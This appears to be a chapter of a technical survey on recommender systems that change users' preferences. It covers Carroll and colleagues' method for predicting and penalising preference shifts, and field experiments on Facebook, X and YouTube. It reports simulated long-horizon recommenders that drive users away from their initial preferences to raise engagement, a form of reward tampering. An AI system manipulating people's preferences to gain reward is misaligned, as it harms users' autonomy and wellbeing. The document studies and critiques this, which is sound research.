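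Unlike designers who assume that preferences are fixed, designers who treat them as influenceable have a reason to keep measuring how users change, even after removing the system's incentive to change them. The system's reward doesn't measure these changes, and the system can still cause them as a side effect.

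## Predicting and penalising preference shifts before deployment

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose predicting how a recommender will change users' preferences before it is launched, because measuring users only afterwards reveals harmful changes once they have happened. They fit a model of how preferences respond to recommendations, use it to simulate users with the new recommender, and compare the resulting preferences with ones the designers trust. The designers can then reject the recommender, or train another with a penalty for the changes. An early version of the paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), presented this as an alternative to making recommenders myopic.

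### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step t, the recommender shows the user a slate s_t, which is a list of items, and the user picks one item x_t. Preferences u_t and items are vectors of the same length, and the engagement value of a pick is

r̂_t(u_t) = u_tᵀx_t.

This is the same product as in matrix factorisation, but u_t can now depend on earlier slates. The user's preferences u_t are part of an internal state z_t, which also includes anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to show. The next state depends on the current state and the slate. The platform observes the slates and the user's choices, but not z_t or u_t.

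To infer preferences from choices, one needs a rule for how preferences produce choices. Carroll and colleagues use

P(x | s_t, u_t) ∝ P(s_t = x) · exp(β xᵀu_t),

where P(s_t = x) is the item's share of the slate and β is how consistently the user picks what they value most. If two items have equal shares and are worth 1 and 0 to the user, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

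The method takes this choice rule as known and learns how preferences change. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the next preferences u_{t+1}. The choice rule is then applied to that distribution and the next slate to predict the next choice, and training adjusts the network to make the user's actual choice more probable. Training therefore requires no preference labels. If people who see many crime dramas later pick them more often from mixed slates, the network can fit those choices by predicting that seeing many crime dramas shifts preferences towards them.

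Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn the choice rule and the preference dynamics together. They argue that the standard algorithm for this needs linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions, and they expect real people to meet neither condition. They assume that the choice rule is known, which is still a weaker assumption than those of Krueger and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans, who wrote the whole rule for preference change by hand.

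### Simulating a new recommender

The trained network can simulate how a new policy would affect an existing user's preferences. It first predicts the user's next preferences from their logged history. The new policy picks a slate, the choice rule generates a simulated choice, and both go into the history before the next step. Averaging many such roll-outs gives the expected preferences at each future step. The network has to make predictions for histories that no earlier recommender produced, which is more likely to work if the logs come from many different recommenders.

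A roll-out from today's history starts with a user whose preferences the old recommender may already have changed. A second network therefore estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. These estimates are less accurate, partly because the second network recovers only the initial preferences and not the rest of the user's internal state. The penalty depends on these estimates because it compares the same user under two policies.

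### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues list two "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag anything that departs from these. This avoids having to define a bad change. The first safe shift, which they call very crude, is no change from the initial preferences u₀ at any step. The second is *natural preference shifts*, the preferences u_t^rnd that the user would have developed under random recommendations. Ideally, they would like to know how people would change if they could see all content and had full control over their own preferences, but no such data can exist.

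The distance between the preferences that policy π produces and a safe trajectory is

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ E[(x_t^π)ᵀu_t^π − (x_t^π)ᵀu_t^safe].

Both terms measure the value of the items the user picks under π, the first using the preferences the user has developed and the second using the reference preferences. If someone has come to value shocking videos at 0.9 and would otherwise have valued them at 0.2, each one they watch adds 0.7 to the difference between the two terms.

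The penalised objective is total engagement minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural shifts. Collecting terms and rescaling gives

Σ E[r̂_t(u_t^π) + ν₁′ r̂_t(u₀, π) + ν₂′ r̂_t(u_t^rnd, π)],

where r̂_t(u₀, π) is the value, by the initial preferences, of what the user picks under π. The experiments set both weights to 1, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. The three terms are versions of what the 2024 paper by Carroll and others calls real-time reward, initial reward and natural shifts reward.

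The first term still rewards real engagement, so the path from recommendations through preferences to reward remains. A path-specific objective would remove that path, whereas the penalty only reduces the reward gained through it. The second term also adds an incentive to preserve preferences, as initial reward did for the Overcooked robot. Carroll and colleagues don't want to keep people's preferences fixed, and they describe the sum of the two terms as a way of hedging between imperfect standards.

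### The experiment

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users start with preferences near 130°. They expect future slates to resemble the most common content in the current one, and their preferences drift towards those that such slates would satisfy. In the simulator, β depends on users' preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. Users choose more consistently near these peaks, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

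The logged data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of length 10. Three quarters were used to train the user model and the rest to check it. The recommenders learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and chose from six possible slates. The discount factor was 0 for the myopic recommenders and 0.99 for the long-horizon ones. In the first test, training and scoring both used the simulated users' exact dynamics.

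| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by driving users away from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but much less. Random recommendations let users drift towards the opposite peak. A user who starts at 130° gives an item at 270° a value of cos 140° ≈ −0.77, which helps to explain the scores near or below zero.

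The penalised long-horizon recommender kept users closer to both references. It got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few platforms would. It got only about 8% less than the myopic recommender. Its high combined score is weak evidence of success, because it was trained to maximise that score. The plots of where users' preferences went are more informative.

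Its users' picks were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by the preferences they had at the time. The "distance" from initial preferences is negative, at −0.93, and scores better under the objective than a distance of zero, so a recommender can score well by serving preferences that its users no longer fully hold.

The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences. They note that not every real setting is like this, and Sparr's simulation was not. The 2022 experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce manipulation, but not how often a platform would need it.

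### Ranking recommenders with a learned model

A platform doesn't know its users' exact dynamics, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with the learned user model. They trained two more long-horizon recommenders entirely on simulated choices from that model, then scored all four with the true dynamics and with the learned model.

| Long-horizon recommender | True engagement | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
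|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on exact dynamics | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on exact dynamics | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on learned model | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on learned model | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

For the penalised recommender, training on the learned model worked almost as well as training on the exact dynamics. The estimated scores also put both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones, so the learned model can rank recommenders that differ a lot. The estimates reverse the order of the two penalised recommenders, although Carroll and colleagues say that the ordering is preserved. Those two scores are so close that the reversal hardly matters.

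The estimates are less reliable as absolute scores, and for the unpenalised recommenders they are too high, making those recommenders look better than they are. One with a true score of 3.36 gets an estimate of 7.17. A platform that approved anything with an estimate above 8 would have approved the recommender whose true score was 6.33. A likely reason is that no recommender in the logs had steered users persistently in one direction, so the network had few examples of what happens when one does. If so, its predictions are worst for the recommenders that are most important to catch. The paper gives no estimated score for the myopic recommender, so it is unclear whether the learned model would rank it above the unpenalised long-horizon ones, which is probably the comparison a platform would care about.

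### If the choice rule is wrong

Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a choice rule with the wrong values of β. Moderate errors had little effect on the network's predictions, but larger errors made them worse. A wrong rule usually also predicts held-out choices less accurately, so a platform could improve its rule by testing it on those choices.

Two choice rules can fit the same choices and imply different preferences. A user who picks the better of two items 73% of the time could have β = 1 and value the items 1 apart, or β = 2 and value them 0.5 apart. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity and report that it caused no trouble in their experiment, where they had restricted the form of the answer. It could cause trouble on a real feed. If people tend to click on whatever is at the top and the assumed rule ignores position, then moving documentaries to the top will lead the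 model to infer that users have developed a taste for them.

Real users also seem to differ in the rules they follow. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, simulated two years of film recommendations for 2,461 people and compared the results with the films those people rated. They tried 14 choice rules, mostly based on list position or popularity. A strong tendency to pick from the top of the list was the rule that most often matched people's mix of genres best, but it was the best fit for only 19% to 26% of users, depending on the recommendation algorithm. Giving each person the rule that fitted them best in hindsight raised the average match only slightly, at most from 0.873 to 0.878. The study didn't test the rule that Carroll and colleagues used, so it doesn't refute that rule, but it gives reason to doubt that any single rule fits everyone. In *From Previous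 Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), the same researchers raise similar doubts about simulations of children's music listening.

### Random recommendations as the natural baseline

A random feed also influences users' preferences. In the experiment, it moved users from around 130° towards 80°, and the penalty treated this drift as natural. The experiment's content was spread evenly around the circle, unlike any real catalogue. If 40% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a random feed will be about 40% gossip, and the preferences users develop from watching it will count as "natural". *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which studies a real platform, models what users share as partly a response to the randomly drawn posts they see.

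Random recommendations aren't necessarily safe either. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) compares policies by how often users click and how often they come to harm. In its results for action films, uniform random recommendations had a harm probability of 0.162, compared with 0.055 for the best policy, and got far fewer clicks.

The experiment made the random baseline unusually easy to estimate. In half of the logged trajectories, users saw the full mix of content 80% of the time, which is close to what a random recommender shows. A platform whose logs come from personalised feeds would have to extrapolate much further.

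*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences, with one cap on the change in any single step and another on the total change. It argues that the appropriate baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development. Where preferences are hidden, it suggests comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation, such as when shown the same test slate every month, which requires no choice rule. Carroll and colleagues had also considered measuring behaviour directly, but were reluctant to lose the underlying preferences.

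### Attempts with real interaction data

Applying the 2022 method to real people requires a record of every slate, including the items the user ignored. The Netflix Prize data, for example, lack such a record. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) fitted a model of changing preferences to real data and tracked changes such as one reader's sudden loss of interest in children's books. But *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that this work is mainly about shifts with external causes. The 2023 work comes closer to modelling self-drifting preferences than influenceable ones. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) bases its rules for influence on psychology and recommends testing them on data from a deployed recommender, but does not do so itself.

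Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, partly addressed this problem using four simulators, two of which learned user behaviour from data. They first showed each simulated user every item on its own to record initial preferences. They then trained standard recommenders on logged interactions and measured how many of the users' clicks went to items they had originally favoured, and how far their preferences moved. By these measures, recommenders that got more clicks generally manipulated users more, and so did recommenders trained on logs from a more manipulative predecessor. The second finding is a problem for anyone hoping to learn safe behaviour from existing logs. But the measures take initial preferences as the standard, so a user who discovers jazz and enjoys it counts as partly manipulated.

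*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) uses the fact that many recommenders choose partly at random. If the platform logs an alternative item it could have shown and the relative probability of showing each, analysts can estimate the average effect of exposure even when hidden preferences influence both what people see and how they respond. Analysts don't have to specify a choice rule or hidden state. But the method estimates the effect of content as the current algorithm delivers it, and doesn't predict how one person's preferences would develop under a new recommender. A lasting effect on behaviour also isn't necessarily a change in preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), for example, interprets engagement that persists after a temporary campaign as preference discovery.

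Other researchers replace the fitted user model with a large language model. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a written profile and a memory of past choices. The language model picks an item from each list and periodically revises the profile. Researchers then don't have to specify a formula for how users choose or how their preferences change, but the language model may not follow the profile. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a trait meant to control only how long simulated users browse also altered what they liked, which distorted the satisfaction scores. A designer could mistake such an error for an effect of the recommender.

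### Using the same model to steer users

A model that predicts how recommendations change preferences can also help a platform change them, which is the aim of research on "proactive recommendation". *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) develops a method for guiding users towards items chosen in advance, and lists studies of preference shifts as one of the field's two main lines of research. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) proposes a way to steer users so that items get fairer exposure. It mentions weaker filter bubbles and more effective advertising as benefits of the approach, and says that most earlier work doesn't clearly specify how to choose the targets.

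In the 2022 experiment, the unpenalised recommender trained on the learned model never interacted with the true users during training. It still got 6.40 in engagement from them, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender trained on their exact dynamics, but its combined score of 3.36 was the lowest of all. The penalised recommender was trained on the same model and differed only in its objective.

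## Evidence that recommendations change real users' preferences

Simulations cannot settle whether tampering happens on real platforms. Tampering requires that recommendations change people's preferences, that the change makes those people engage more later, and that training has led the recommender to choose items because they have this effect. Most experiments on real people test only whether recommendations change preferences. Some also measure engagement, but there is very little evidence about what deployed recommenders have learned.

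The tampering literature also combines opinions, tastes and habits in one preference node. An opinion is a view about the world, such as whether the minimum wage should rise or how decent the other party's voters are. A taste is how much someone enjoys a kind of item. A habit is something a person regularly does, such as opening an app or reading the accounts they follow. These don't have to change together. For example, someone can come to despise a politician and still scroll as much as before.

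### Opposing views and predicted tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans modelled their polarising rule on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues. Bail's team paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other side. The Republicans became more conservative. The Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was so small that it could have been due to chance. The simulation applies the polarising rule equally to left-wing and right-wing users, but the experiment clearly supports it only for right-wing users.

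Bail's team also chose the messages, so the experiment doesn't show that any recommender would choose them. The effect on opinions is uncertain too. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that large field experiments that showed people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

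In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) played ten-second excerpts to 30 people who had already rated the songs. Before each excerpt, a recommendation system displayed a prediction of whether the listener would like it. One system was right 80% of the time, another 50% and another 20%, and the listeners were not told which was which. After each excerpt, they rated the song from 1 to 9.

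A "dislike" prediction lowered the ratings of songs that people already liked by 0.78 points on average, and a "like" prediction raised the ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Listeners trusted the accurate system more, and this difference appeared within the first ten trials. Trust mattered only for "dislike" predictions. The researchers adjusted each song for its rating under the 50% system and found that a "dislike" prediction from the 80% system produced ratings 0.26 points lower than the same prediction from the 20% system. They found no such difference for "like" predictions.

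This is a noticeable effect for a single cue, but people gave their ratings seconds after it. They may have enjoyed the song less, or only moved their rating towards the prediction. These ratings can't show whether the change lasts until the next day or affects what people choose to play.

The music was the same whatever the prediction, so a recommendation can apparently influence people through the predicted rating shown with it as well as through its content. If a service displays its predictions and then trains on users' ratings, those ratings could move towards the predictions, leading the service to overestimate how accurately it predicts users' preferences.

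### Field experiments on feeds

The best-known null results come from experiments that academics ran in cooperation with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, reduced reshared posts, moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, and removed political ads. According to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), none of these changes affected polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did reduce how much people used the platforms and substantially changed the political content they saw.

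*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on a purpose-built imitation of YouTube, with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Some participants got balanced lists, while others got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

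The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals chose them 6 points more often. But opinions hardly moved, although the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two groups shifted detectably, by 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. The side that the *first* video took did affect moderates' opinions, with estimated effects two or three times the size that the experiments could detect.

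*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to look for posts with hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved such posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while control groups kept their usual feeds. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees.

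The added posts matched the participants' own politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could polarise users only by showing them posts from the other side, which meant giving up clicks. If hostile posts from a user's own side can also polarise them, a recommender may not have to give up clicks. It could show these posts because users respond to them immediately, and polarise users as a side effect.

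Stray and colleagues used the same technique for longer and on more platforms. Over six months around the 2024 election, their extension altered the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for people randomly assigned to one of five new rankings. One ranking moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another inserted news from a range of credible outlets. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

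Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm that X was running in the summer of 2023, whereas the researchers in the studies above all designed the altered feeds themselves. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and the team paid 4,965 people to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Some therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

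Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions. With the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% without it. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, although three times as many people were in that comparison. Neither switch affected party allegiance or feelings about the parties.

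| Experiment | People and duration | Comparison | Effect on opinions | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 election | Usual algorithmic feed | None detected | Lower |
| Liu and colleagues, slanted lists | 8,883 over four experiments, about 23 minutes | Balanced lists | Almost none | Longer sessions in one group, shorter in another |
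| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved or added | 1,256, one week | Usual X feed | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues, five new rankings | 9,386, up to six months | Usual feeds | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Up on X, down on Facebook and Reddit |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206, seven weeks | Chronological feed | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on issues | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
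| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759, seven weeks | Algorithmic feed | None detected | Possibly slightly lower |

### Why some experiments find an effect

Duration explains some of the differences, but longer experiments don't consistently find larger effects. Liu and colleagues stress that results from 23 minutes of viewing can't rule out effects that build up over months or years. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for months and measured a slightly smaller change than Piccardi and colleagues did after a week.

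The choice of outcome probably matters more. X's own algorithm changed views on issues without changing feelings about the parties, while reranking hostile posts did change those feelings. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may be more malleable than political identities. That can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the other party in a week by reranking posts that attack it. Those posts were directly about the opinion that changed. A chronological feed changes many things about the content at once, and their effects on any one opinion may be small or cancel out.

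An experiment's results also depend on which feeds it compares. Switching an algorithm off for people who have used it for years tests whether its effects reverse. If they don't, the experiment will find no effect, even if the original one was large. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds found no political effects.

The study also found that people who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, which is a likely reason the effect persisted. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so posts from these accounts still appear after the person switches the algorithm off. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those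 of people who had never left the chronological feed.

Following an activist may reflect a new taste or opinion, but the list of followed accounts is part of the platform's record and keeps affecting the feed without any further change in the user. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a solitary user's opinions drift back towards their starting point when the user stops clicking on recommendations. The X users' opinions didn't drift back, but the experiment doesn't refute the model, because the accounts they had found through the algorithm were still in their feeds. Deactivating an account also removes the followed accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook altogether reduced polarisation in an earlier experiment.

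Switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off could also have had different effects because the two groups contained different kinds of users. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics barely changed the results, but people who want more control over their feed might still react differently to an algorithm.

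### Whether changed users engage more

Tampering benefits a recommender only if people engage more *because* their preferences have changed. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so people would probably have used X more even if their opinions had stayed the same. In the YouTube experiments, slanted lists lengthened one group of moderates' sessions by 7.3 minutes and shortened another's by 4.9, without a detectable change of opinion in either group.

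The engagement results in the 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper are inconclusive. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in their control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2%, compared with 5.0% in their control group. Both differences suggest that hostility increases engagement, but either could be due to chance. Even if the differences were real, they would combine people's reactions to the hostile posts themselves with any effect of their changed feelings on later clicks.

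Stray and colleagues' rankings made people less polarised. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. These results don't suggest that polarised users are reliably more valuable to a platform, though these figures too include the direct effect of showing people different posts.

A better test would alter some people's feeds for a few weeks, then give everyone the same feed and compare how much the two groups click. If the researchers also reset records such as the list of followed accounts, any remaining difference would come from a change in the people themselves. This would measure how much the altered feeds affected clicks by changing preferences, which is the effect an instrumental control incentive depends on.

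Judging from the available numbers, a single post appears to have a small effect. Piccardi and colleagues' extension added about 11 hostile posts a day for seven days, about 76 in total, and users' feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, seven posts raise a user's chance of clicking from 0.4 to about 0.58. The two measures can't be compared directly, but a 2.5-degree change seems unlikely to affect clicks by anywhere near that much.

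Moods may be a more plausible route. In surveys shown within the feed, people who saw more hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale than controls did. Piccardi and colleagues found no such difference when they asked about emotions after the experiment. A recommender that planned a few minutes ahead could in principle use even a brief angry mood, much as in the example with two posts. The surveys don't show whether angrier users click more on the next post.

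### Users who resist or steer their feeds

People also adapt to recommenders. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which users report choosing what to consume strategically, and Shirali cites evidence that people exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from users with other tastes. Both use this behaviour to motivate models in which users protect themselves or get better recommendations.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's rule, by which users click less once their opinion has drifted too far, can eventually stop them from clicking almost entirely. In the earlier example, two clicks in a row moved a user's opinion from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.26. Suppose the user tolerates a drift of less than 0.25 and halves their probability of clicking each time they exceed it. They then exceed it whenever they click twice in a row. As long as there is any chance of clicking, this will eventually happen again,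 so the probability falls towards zero. The decline is slow, because at a probability of one in eight, it takes 72 recommendations on average for the user to click twice in a row. But under the rule, the probability never rises again, even after the opinion has returned almost to 0, whereas real people would presumably start clicking more again at some point.

To protect themselves from the drift, users would also have to notice it. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants reported no impact on their experience of X, and many of the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that many users wouldn't know when to start protecting themselves.

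Some users try to influence what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to affect other people's feeds. The sample is small, but the practice doesn't seem to be rare. Users have also organised campaigns to boost creators they believe an algorithm suppresses, including marginalised authors on TikTok.

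Such campaigns can work because recommenders infer one person's tastes from other people's behaviour. When a method such as matrix factorisation keeps only the strongest patterns in the data, it may miss a small group's tastes and recommend popular items instead. If enough mainstream users engage with a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to keep. Fedorova and colleagues tested this on records from Goodreads, a site where readers list their books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on records in which many mainstream readers had each added a niche book and some earlier books by niche authors. The retrained model gave better recommendations to readers of niche books, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

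Mainstream readers would have changed only their behaviour, in response to what they believed about the algorithm, but an analyst who inferred preferences from the altered records would conclude that they had developed a taste for niche books. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a successful campaign benefits a platform that maximises engagement, because the participants interact with more content than they otherwise would. More clicks after a change in recommendations are therefore not enough to show that tastes have changed.

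### Whether deployed systems have learned to use the effect

None of these studies shows a deployed recommender shifting people's preferences because the shift increased its reward. The experiment on X's algorithm comes closest, since a real system changed opinions and increased engagement, but the changes in opinion could be a side effect. Tampering would be easiest to recognise if a recommender got more clicks later by first showing people posts they were unlikely to respond to. X's algorithm favoured posts that were already very popular, as one would expect from a system that seeks an immediate response. This doesn't rule out tampering, because a post's popularity is only a rough guide to whether a particular user will click on it. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Those preferences, rather than anything the system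 learned about engagement, could explain the conservative slant.

The evidence suggests that YouTube's recommender does not make users more partisan. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi et al. (2024) used automated accounts that first imitated the viewing histories of real users. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history within about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more gradually. They conclude that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, recommendations have played "if anything, a moderating role". Liu and colleagues likewise found that extreme videos in their data led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

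A recommender that had learned to profit from partisan viewers would have an incentive to keep them partisan, so this rapid adjustment is evidence against tampering of that kind. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so they can show how recommendations respond to viewing (the response incentive) but not whether the system gains by influencing the viewer. The results also concern political content and wouldn't reveal a system that had learned to make people keener on, say, short videos.

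Small effects on individuals don't settle whether recommendations change preferences. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect differences too small to find in an experiment with a few thousand, and some deployed recommenders use reinforcement learning over hours or days. Companies that run recommenders could test for tampering directly. They could select items that their system ranks highly for long-term value despite predicting few immediate clicks, show them to a random group of users, and check whether the extra engagement comes from what the system has learned about these users or from a change in what they like. Outside researchers can alter a feed with a browser extension, but they can't see the scores that produced it.
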